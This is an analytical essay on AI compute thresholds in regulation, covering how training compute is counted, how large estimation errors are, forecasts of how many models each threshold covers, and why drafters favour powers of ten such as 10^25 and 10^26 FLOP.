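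If the invented company had recomputed every activation during pre-training, its chips would have performed 9.3×10^24 operations in that stage instead of 7×10^24. Adding the reinforcement learning would bring the total to 10.3×10^24 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Adding the synthetic data as well would bring it to 12.8×10^24, not counting any failed experiments.

### Merged models and borrowed weights

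The choice of rule can also change the total tenfold when a developer combines models. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, each with 10^25 FLOP, and joins them into a mixture of experts. The total is 10^26 FLOP if the developer adds the ten amounts, but 10^25 if it takes the largest. Only the sum exceeds the AI Act's threshold, because a model must use more than 10^25 FLOP to exceed it.

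The Commission would add up the compute behind all the weights in the combined model. For a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest amount of compute behind any one of the separate models, arguing that the combination mostly uses abilities those models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of this and would reconsider if it happened.

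They have a different rule for merging, in which a developer averages the parameters of several models into a single set. The total is then the sum of the models' compute, with any shared training counted once. If the ten models had all started from the same base model, trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, and each had then received 1×10^24 FLOP of further training, the total would be 1.9×10^25 FLOP. Adding up each model's full compute would count the base model's training ten times.

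Models that start from another company's published weights raise a similar question. Composer 2.5, a coding model Cursor released in May 2026, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Cursor, *Introducing Composer 2.5*). According to *Model Drop* (2026), 85 per cent of the total compute went into Cursor's own training. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* splits the remaining 15 per cent equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

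The Commission would include the compute used to produce Kimi's weights, but Casper and colleagues would exempt it because Cursor obtained the weights free from someone else. On these figures, including it makes the total about 18 per cent larger. For a company that contributed only 1 per cent of the compute, including the rest would make the total a hundred times larger. Cursor's own training used more than five times as much compute as the original model's training, far above the one-third criterion that the Commission applies to modified models.

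### How much of training the disputed items now take up

These choices mattered less when pre-training accounted for nearly all training compute. Epoch AI estimates that its share was 90 to 99 per cent when the EU drafted the AI Act. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

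Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger item. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first major reasoning model, probably used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Erben and colleagues report that post-training used about 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's compute budget. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, a company whose reasoning training started at 10 per cent of its pre-training compute would reach parity within about five months, and reinforcement learning would become the largest item if the growth continued.

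Recent evidence on the current share is patchy. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the leading laboratories as intent on scaling up reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on this scaling. The highest figure is Composer 2.5's 85 per cent, but it isn't the share of reinforcement learning alone, since Cursor also continued the pre-training. It also isn't typical of a company that trains a model from scratch, because Cursor didn't have to train the model it started from.

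Research on the best way to divide a compute budget doesn't show how the leading companies have divided theirs, either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from fitted results and concludes that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls, and that pre-training always takes the largest share. Both papers concern what developers should do under particular assumptions.

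There is even less evidence about synthetic data. The phi-4 figure of 25 per cent is for a model known for its unusually heavy use of such data. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, but we can't convert a task count into FLOP without knowing how much computation went into writing each task.

### What a definition can settle

A law or guideline can settle a disagreement over what to include, but it cannot correct a random measurement error, such as an estimate that is too high or too low because an engineer misjudged the utilisation of the chips. In the invented example, the gap between 8×10^24 and 10.5×10^24 FLOP is exactly the 2.5×10^24 used to generate data, so a rule on whether to count that computation would remove the gap, while better measurement would not reduce it. The 30 per cent margin of error in the EU's guidelines is meant for difficulties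 in estimation and does not entitle a provider to leave out an item that counts.

Detailed records make the rule easier to revise. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. A regulator with separate amounts for pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation could recalculate the total under a new rule, which it could not do from a single figure of 8×10^24.

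Some borderline cases would remain. The Commission counts samples that a developer discards but excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation. If a company rejects an entire batch of generated text and starts again with better instructions, the rejected batch could fit either description. Epoch AI notes another difficult case, Kimi K2, whose developer used models to create whole training environments, including the tasks, tools and grading criteria. Regulators could resolve such cases with further guidance, since the dispute is about how to classify the work, not how much was done.

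A broader definition can also make counting less accurate. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training material for phi-4. A company in that position could log every token exactly, but it doesn't know how many operations the other firm's model performs for each one. The uncertainty grows with datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed, according to Erben and colleagues. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the market price of compute, though this could still leave the company unsure of the actual FLOP.

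## Does an error of two or three times make a finer threshold meaningless?

Suppose a legislature is choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 2×10^25 FLOP, and the only estimates of training compute are uncertain by a factor of three. A model estimated at 1.5×10^25 FLOP could have used anywhere from 5×10^24 to 4.5×10^25, so an inspector could not tell whether it was below both thresholds, between them or above both. A critic could therefore call the 2 in 2×10^25 false precision, because nobody could check training compute that exactly.

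The same reasoning even seems to favour powers of ten. If a compute count can be off by a factor of three in either direction, each limit has a zone of doubt around it. The zone around 10^25 runs from about 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25, and the zone around 10^26 from about 3.3×10^25 to 3×10^26, so the two don't quite overlap. The zone around 2×10^25 runs from about 6.7×10^24 to 6×10^25, and on a logarithmic scale about two thirds of it overlaps with the zone around 10^25. With errors this large, an inspector can reliably tell which limits a model has passed only if the limits are roughly ten times apart.

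An error of two or three times is a good reason not to set several limits close together, but a weak reason to put a single limit at 10^25. Limits of 3×10^24, 3×10^25 and 3×10^26 are also ten times apart, and a law with only one limit has no other limit to confuse it with. Rounding 2×10^25 down to 10^25 doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate either. The range where an estimate could fall on the wrong side of the limit moves down with the limit, and if estimates can be off by three times in either direction, the top of that range is still nine times the bottom.

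### The odds for a single model

An estimate and its error band together give the probability that a model has passed a limit. Assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be twice too high as twice too low. If the true value lies within a factor f of the estimate 90 per cent of the time, then

P(true compute > limit) = Φ(1.645 × log(estimate ÷ limit) ÷ log f)

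where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The constant 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent in each tail.

For an outsider's estimate, f can be 3, the range Epoch AI gives for its "confident" entries. A model estimated at 5×10^24 is at half the 10^25 limit, so the formula gives Φ(−1.04), or 15 per cent. For a developer's own count, f can be 1.3, which treats the EU's 30 per cent margin as a 90 per cent band.

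| Estimate (FLOP) | Over 10^25, f = 3 | Over 10^25, f = 1.3 | Over 2×10^25, f = 3 | Over 2×10^25, f = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 | 15% | under 0.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 9×10^24 | 44% | 25% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5×10^25 | 73% | 99% | 33% | 4% |
| 3×10^25 | 95% | over 99.9% | 73% | 99% |

The critic is right that an outsider often can't tell whether a model exceeds the limit. An estimate of 1.5×10^25 leaves real doubt under either limit. Even then, the choice of limit matters, because the model probably exceeds the lower one and probably doesn't exceed the higher one. The developer has little doubt under either limit.

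Another test is how often separate estimates would put two models in the wrong order if they truly used 10^25 and 2×10^25 FLOP. With errors of a factor of three, the estimates would reverse the order 23 per cent of the time. With errors of 30 per cent, they would do so about once in a thousand times.

These odds assume no prior knowledge of where models cluster. If smaller models are much more common than larger ones, a model with an estimate near the limit is more likely to be a smaller model whose compute was overestimated, and its true chance of exceeding the limit is lower than the table gives. The assumption was reasonable for at least 2023. For that year, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found five, six and six new models in successive half orders of magnitude below the largest training run to date. The counts for 2020 to 2022 were less even. A developer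 who plans a training run to finish just under the limit would also change the odds.

Outsiders' estimates can be off by more than a factor of three, particularly when they rest on test scores. Epoch AI checked that method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5. In two of the seven published comparisons, the estimate was above 10^25 FLOP although the model had used less. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5×10^25, and a Llama 3 model used 6.3×10^24 but was estimated at 2×10^25.

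Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and runs to the middle of 2025. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. A regulator that relied on such estimates would face many disputed cases wherever it set the limit.

Under the AI Act, however, the provider both counts the operations and decides the size of the training run. The difference between the two limits is substantial when the provider makes that decision. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, assuming a low rental price for H100 chips. On the same assumption, a threshold of 2×10^25 would let a developer spend up to about $14 million on computation without exceeding it.

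### How many models a shift affects

A threshold also determines how many models a regulator has to supervise. Kumar and Manning forecast this number by projecting the total compute available for AI and assigning 30 to 40 per cent of it to training released models. They then divided this among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028 they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

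The forecasts cover only powers of ten, so the table's figures for thresholds that start with a 2 or a 3 are rough interpolations. They assume that models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one power of ten and the next.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it, end of 2026 | Models above it, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | 165 |
| 2×10^25 (interpolated) | 61 | 140 |
| 3×10^25 (interpolated) | 52 | 125 |
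| 10^26 | 24 | 81 |
| 2×10^26 (interpolated) | 17 | 65 |
| 3×10^26 (interpolated) | 14 | 55 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 27 |

Doubling the EU's threshold would remove about 16 of the 77 models at the end of 2026, and tripling it would remove about 25. If the number of models instead falls by a constant percentage with each step up in size, doubling would remove about 23 and tripling about 33. These numbers are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models will never be sold in Europe, and that firms that modify models may add to the total.

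Errors in individual estimates have little effect on such totals because they work in both directions. Suppose models are spread evenly at the density in the table, 53 for each order of magnitude, and the estimates have independent errors, with 90 per cent of them within a factor of three of the true value. About six models below 10^25 would then appear to be above it, and about six above it would appear to be below. These errors roughly cancel, so the total would typically be wrong by about three models, whereas doubling the threshold would change it by 16. If there are more models just below the threshold than just above it, as in the second kind of interpolation, the errors also inflate the total by about 6 per cent, or four to five models.

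An error that all developers share shifts the effective threshold instead of cancelling out. If everyone counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation instead of two, every total would halve, and as many models would exceed the threshold as if the legislature had doubled it. A legislature that sets a threshold without setting the counting rules has therefore only partly decided which models it covers.

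Shifting the threshold had a larger effect on the models on Epoch AI's list, most of which date from a time when 10^25 was close to the frontier. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate. Nine of those are below 2×10^25, 13 are below 3×10^25 and two are above 10^26. With a threshold of 2×10^25, the oil company Aramco, the start-up Inflection and Nvidia would have no model above it among the 25. The French company Mistral would have one, Mistral Large 2, but its estimate is 2.1×10^25, so the chance that its actual compute exceeds the threshold is barely better than even.

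Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a threshold would cover if it moved with the largest training run so far. A threshold at a tenth of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and one about 3.2 times below it would cover six to eight. Raising the threshold by a factor of 3.2 therefore roughly halves the number of models covered. A moving threshold would also rarely be a power of ten. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and a tenth of that is 5×10^25.

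### How reliable the forecasts are

The early evidence favours the forecasts. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. This is a modest test because they had set the size of that year's largest model from the data. For the end of 2025, the median forecast was 45, with a range of 32 to 64. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models by April 2025, and its list of 33 a few months later is consistent with a year-end total somewhat above 40. The list ends too early to test the forecasts for 2026.

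Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method, based on investment in the largest training run and the historical spread of model sizes. It predicts about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's medians for the first three dates are 7, 24 and 47. The gap between the two forecasts for 2028 is about as large as the effect of moving the threshold by a factor of three.

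Epoch AI also tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. It was wrong by five models on average across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Its scenarios for the start of 2027 still range from about 10 to about 80 models above 10^26, depending mainly on how many companies keep investing. Erben and colleagues are even less certain, with intervals that extend from 25 to 2,007 for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026.

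A legislature that chose 2×10^25 because it wanted exactly 61 models would be relying on more precision than the forecast has. Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25 at the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models, which easily includes the effect of doubling the threshold. The forecasts are better suited to comparing two thresholds, because the higher one covers fewer models in every scenario. Erben and colleagues, for example, want a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU's to 10^26. In the median forecast, that threshold would cover 24 models at the end of 2026, and 2×10^26 would cover 17. The higher threshold fits their aim slightly better, but the forecast is too uncertain to give that difference much weight.

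### The same factors as months of growth

Because developers keep using more compute, a change in the threshold also amounts to a delay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of four to six times a year. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes

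12 × log F ÷ log g

months to grow by a factor F.

| Growth per year | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.4 months | 9.1 months | 14.4 months | 30.2 months |
| 4 times | 2.3 months | 6.0 months | 9.5 months | 19.9 months |
| 4.5 times | 2.1 months | 5.5 months | 8.8 months | 18.4 months |
| 5 times | 2.0 months | 5.2 months | 8.2 months | 17.2 months |
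| 6 times | 1.8 months | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 15.4 months |

At the current rate of growth, frontier models reach 2×10^25 FLOP about five months after they reach 10^25. A developer's counting error of 30 per cent equals two months of growth, and an outsider's error of three times equals eight months. A tenfold increase takes almost a year and a half. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and note that a six-month period would have to allow for a doubling of training compute. If a regulator followed this advice but used only powers of ten, a tenfold increase would be too large at most of its reviews.

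Delays in legislation can matter far more than a threshold's first digit. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable 32 months after negotiators agreed on them in December 2023. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it increases about seventyfold in that time. The largest known training runs have grown tenfold, from 5×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 to 5×10^26 for Grok 4, although leading companies often publish no figures. Even a tenfold increase is five times as large as the twofold difference between 10^25 and 2×10^25.

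The growth rate describes the leading models as a group, and a single company's models can depart from it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, and that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less compute than its predecessor.

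Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, which the leading developers may reach by about 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but Epoch AI warns that the top companies will find it harder to keep expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips as their share of that supply grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, the first row of the table would apply, and doubling the threshold would delay when training runs reach it by nine months instead of five.

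### How much compute a dangerous capability needs

Even with a perfect count of training compute, a regulator could not tell from it whether a model is dangerous, because compute is only a proxy for risk. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it is a poor proxy, and that fixed thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical ways to enforce compute rules, quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The review also calls the steady improvement of algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute.

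Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.8 to 5.3 times, and it considers the pace poorly determined. On the fastest estimate, a model trained a year later needs 1.9×10^24 FLOP to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP. On the slowest, it needs 5.6×10^24.

The gap between these estimates widens with time. After three years, the same capability would need about six times less compute at the slow rate and about 150 times less at the fast one. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 30 times less, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

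This uncertainty can be combined with counting error. If the two are independent and both ranges are 90 per cent bands, the logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

(log combined factor)² = (log proxy factor)² + (log counting factor)²

A threefold counting error by an outsider raises the overall uncertainty from a factor of 5 to about 7, while a developer's error of 30 per cent raises it only to 5.2. With a developer's count, almost all the uncertainty about capability therefore comes from the proxy, and better counting would hardly reduce it. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation covers only one weakness of the proxy.

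Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems step by step, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its high setting, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o with little extra compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest competition problems in MATH. Epoch AI believes that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The total compute counted towards a threshold would rise by less than a tenth, well within the EU's permitted margin of error.

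Some of that improvement came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, which uses compute after training has ended. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to the training total by having it produce many answers and selecting the best, or by giving it tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, scored much higher with tools than without them. Its training compute is the same either way, so a training-compute threshold can't distinguish the two cases, whether the limit is 10^25 or 2×10^25.

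Overall progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year. Regulators who relied on the older models to estimate the capability gained from a given increase in compute would have underestimated the newer ones.

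### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler cite Hooker, accept much of her argument, and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". In their account, more compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. None of these links is reliable. A few abilities have got worse with scale, others seem to appear suddenly, and the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

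They draw a different conclusion from Hooker's. They think a threshold should act only as an initial filter that separates the few models worth examining from the many that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Regulators would then test the capabilities of the models above it and base the stricter requirements on the results. They compare this to the practice of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

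Such a filter can be useful despite a large proxy error. Regulators can apply it before a model is ready to test, and it is hard to game because a developer who cuts compute while using the same algorithms gets a weaker model. Epoch AI lists the proxy's weaknesses but still expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

Hooker's objection still applies where developers can reach the frontier without the most compute, because a filter does not help with models it lets through. Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute and leaving later improvements to the capability tests. That advice is now harder to defend, because if reasoning training becomes the largest part of the total, a filter that ignores it could miss the models that most need testing. By 2025 Heim had co-authored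 the study by Erben and colleagues, which counts reinforcement learning.

The harm from a proxy error depends on what happens above the threshold. Under the AI Act, providers and the Commission can still correct errors in either direction. The bans in the draft treaties have no such second stage, so the defence of thresholds as a first filter does not apply to them. Heim and Koessler also say that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, but the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training at a tenth of the level where the EU's extra duties begin. Supporters of a ban could reply that they want to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all, and that tests on a finished model come too late for that.

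The purpose of the threshold also determines which way it should move. A regulator that wants to keep covering the same capabilities has to lower it, while one that wants to keep supervising roughly the same number of leading models has to raise it. Starting from 10^25, the first regulator's threshold would be between 1.9×10^24 and 5.6×10^24 after a year, and the second's would be 5×10^25. The two would differ by a factor of 9 to 26, much more than any plausible error in a developer's count.

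## Why do people who set limits under uncertainty choose round numbers?

A developer can count training compute accurately enough to comply with a limit of 2×10^25 FLOP, so counting error does not explain why nearly every drafter has chosen a power of ten. Uncertainty about how compute relates to danger is much larger, but it doesn't favour 10^25 over 2×10^25 either. Round numbers can act as focal points when several parties negotiate, but other explanations apply even to an official drafting a rule alone.

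### Rounding to match what is known

A person who is unsure of a quantity can give a coarse answer, which is more likely to be right, or a fine one, which tells the listener more. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, they asked participants to rank estimates by preference. One pair of estimates for the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987 was "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told participants that the correct answer was 159, which only the second range contains, but 90 per cent still preferred the first.

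A power of ten is a coarse answer. If a drafter rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, 10^25 stands for anything from 3.2×10^24 to 3.2×10^25. If they round to one digit, 2×10^25 stands for only 1.5×10^25 to 2.5×10^25. A drafter whose best guess is 2×10^25, but who could easily be wrong by a factor of three, might write 10^25 to avoid suggesting more knowledge than they have. But in the United Nations example, most participants gave up accuracy for a more informative answer, so a drafter who wanted to please them would write 2×10^25.

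Listeners also tend to hear round numbers as approximate. *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, by the linguist Manfred Krifka, offers an explanation that assumes speakers prefer number words that are short or that name prominent points on a scale. If a speaker says that 97 people came to a meeting instead of using the easier "one hundred", the listener infers that the exact number matters. A speaker who says "one hundred" could mean exactly 100 or a nearby number such as 97 or 104. Because the loose reading covers many values and the exact reading only one, the loose reading is more likely to be correct. Krifka's argument is theoretical, and linguists still dispute whether people read round numbers loosely by default.

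Readers may infer from a round threshold that the people who set it were unsure where to put it, but a court would still treat 10^25 FLOP as an exact limit rather than an approximate one. A model trained with 1.01×10^25 FLOP exceeds it.

Legislators also choose round limits for things that people can count exactly. Fortune (2023) reported that the Commission could designate further models under the AI Act partly by whether they had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California's SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company can count its business users and add up its bills, so the rounding must reflect either doubt about where the limit belongs or habit.

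In comments on a draft Californian policy report, the legal research group LawAI conceded that there is "something inherently arbitrary" about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. It argued that governments in other fields set such limits anyway, because most characteristics vary continuously and have no natural cutoff.

### Numbers that come to mind first

People use some numbers as reference points for others. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed this in *Cognitive Reference Points* (1975) by giving participants pairs of numbers to place in sentences such as "... is essentially ...". They tended to put the round number second, saying that 103 is essentially 100 but not that 100 is essentially 103. In another task, participants placed one number at a distance from a fixed number to show how different the two felt. They placed it closer when the fixed number was the round one.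 Rosch found the same asymmetry with colours and line angles, where the reference points were stimuli such as pure red or a vertical line.

Landmark numbers are also unusually common in language. In *Cross-linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words* (1992), Stanislas Dehaene and Jacques Mehler compared how often number words occur in seven languages. Larger numbers were generally rarer, but the frequency rose again at values such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Dehaene and Mehler considered whether notation, sampling or the environment could produce this pattern, and concluded that the cause was mostly psychological.

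These studies explain why a drafter might think of 10 before 13, but they don't fully explain the AI thresholds. In *On Round Numbers* (2001), Carel Jansen and Mathijs Pollmann studied which numbers people use in approximations and found that doubling or halving a power of ten also produces round numbers, such as 20 and 50. Many currencies follow the same pattern, with coins and notes for 1, 2 and 5 units. If drafters were only choosing numbers that come easily to mind, some of the 15 fixed totals in AI laws and proposals should begin with a 2 or a 5, but 14 begin with a 1 and the other with a 3.

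Whether a number is round also depends on the unit. A limit of 65 miles per hour is about 105 kilometres per hour. If engineers counted a multiplication and the following addition as one operation, the limit of 10^25 would become 5×10^24. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, so the same limit is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days. A model's danger doesn't depend on the unit, so the roundness of 10^25 can't be evidence that risk begins there.

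### Scientific notation and logarithmic charts

Charts of training compute usually have a logarithmic scale, because the models on them differ by many factors of ten. The labelled lines are typically powers of ten, such as 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. A drafter who wants a limit just above today's models will find a line already drawn there, whereas 2×10^25 and 5×10^25 fall in the unlabelled space between lines. This explains the shortage of limits beginning with 2 or 5 better than the ordinary salience of round numbers does.

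Brevity is a weaker explanation. In the notation most laws use, 10^26 is shorter than 2×10^26. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that people often write such values as 1e26 or 2e26, which are equally long. The values can also be equally long in words. Will Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, gave the American threshold as 100 million billion billion operations, and 200 million billion billion is just as short.

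European officials seem to think in powers of ten even when they aren't setting a limit. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* illustrated its draft rules with imaginary models trained with 10^23 and 10^20 FLOP. The European Commission's final guidelines, published in July, raised the threshold tenfold and used imaginary models trained with 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. Any figure on the correct side of the threshold would have illustrated the rule. The choice of powers of ten suggests a habit of thought, but these examples can't show how much of it comes from charts and how much from notation. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same data on charts with different labels and asking each to propose a limit.

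### Setting a limit beside GPT-4

The reported accounts of how officials chose the American threshold are about where it fell relative to existing models. According to CIO Dive, a senior official told reporters in 2023 that, as the official understood it, the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market". The official called it a forward-looking measure for the next generation. Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing, similarly told Henshall that officials had set the threshold to miss current models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones.

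OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable public model at the time, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Henshall also cited Epoch AI's finding that training compute had been doubling every six months. From these two figures, one can estimate how long the leading models would have taken to reach various limits.

| Possible threshold (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute | Months to reach it |
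|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5×10^25 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 10^26 | 5 | 14 |
| 2×10^26 | 10 | 20 |
| 10^27 | 50 | 34 |

The officials' aim would have allowed at least the first three values, and perhaps the fourth. It explains why they didn't choose 10^25 or 10^27, but it leaves a wide choice in between. The only power of ten in between is 10^26. A range that spans a factor of ten nearly always contains exactly one power of ten, so a drafter who knows the right limit only to within an order of magnitude, and who prefers powers of ten for any reason, will nearly always have only one option.

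Officials also had little reason to look for a more precise number, because the threshold was a placeholder. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting rules should cover, and the threshold applied only until the Secretary did so. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called it an arbitrary threshold for the short term.

California's SB 1047 kept the figure for a related reason. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the threshold a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He said developers had already tested the public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and the bill would not cover those models. His argument supports a limit above the tested models, but 5×10^25 might also have met that requirement.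 KSL reported that no public model had reached California's threshold about ten months after the executive order, which is consistent with the table's estimate of 14 months.

Less is known about how negotiators chose the European figure. At a press conference after the December 2023 political agreement, the Commission said it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. It added that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind, and that companies were best placed to work out whether their models were covered.

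Outside experts nevertheless compared the threshold with GPT-4 immediately. Fortune cited experts as saying that only GPT-4 would automatically meet it. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) thought Google's Gemini and one or two other models might also exceed the threshold, and he considered it too high.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute falls between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold of 10^25 would have covered the model and the American threshold of 10^26 would not. Both thresholds are consistent with regulators deciding whether to cover the leading model, then choosing the nearest power of ten below or above its compute. Officials' own accounts support the first step for the American threshold. For the European threshold, the procedure is an inference from the result, and the Commission's remark about important models supports it only loosely.

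### Converting operations into dollars

A drafter might instead start from a budget. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated what a developer would spend on computation to reach each threshold. He assumed H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, or 8×10^14 operations a second, and a rental price of $2 an hour. A chip then performs 2.88×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million. Clark added 50 per cent for faults and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

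These results are close enough to $100 million and $10 million to suggest that officials had a budget in mind, though Clark doesn't say so. The match is partly accidental, because it depends on his assumptions. Without his allowance for failures, the amounts are about $69 million and $7 million. If the same chips had trained in a 16-bit format, which is half as fast, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $208 million with the allowance. For the older A100 chip, Clark calculated $119 million, or $179 million with the allowance.

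The order of events doesn't support the budget explanation either. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million to $100 million and notes that this agrees with the $100 million test in SB 1047. But the executive order had already used 10^26 without a cost test, and California added the dollar figure later. The budget figure more likely came from the compute threshold than the reverse. $100 million is also a power of ten, so even if the budget had come first, we would still need to explain why it was not $80 million.

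The conversion was more useful for predicting which companies the rules would affect. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected when drafting the law. In December 2023, experts could name between one and four models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list had 33 by mid-2025.

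### How the Commission moved from 10^22 to 10^23

The best-documented choice is the Commission's threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because officials published the models they based it on. They started from a recital in the AI Act under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as having significant generality. The recital doesn't define a large amount, so officials looked for a typical value in the training compute of widely used models with about a billion parameters. The power of ten they arrived at therefore depends on another power of ten, the recital's billion parameters.

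In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, listed four examples, trained with 3×10^21, 2×10^22, 7.5×10^22 and 1.2×10^23 FLOP. The largest amount was 40 times the smallest. The AI Office said the typical amount was approximately 10^22 and proposed that figure, but did not say how it had averaged the four.

The choice of average makes a tenfold difference here after rounding to the nearest power of ten. The geometric mean, which is the average on a logarithmic scale, is 2.7×10^22, which rounds to 10^22. The midpoint of the two middle values on the same scale is 3.9×10^22, which rounds to 10^23 because it is above the dividing line of 3.2×10^22. Officials who rounded to one digit would have chosen between 3×10^22 and 4×10^22, a difference of only a third.

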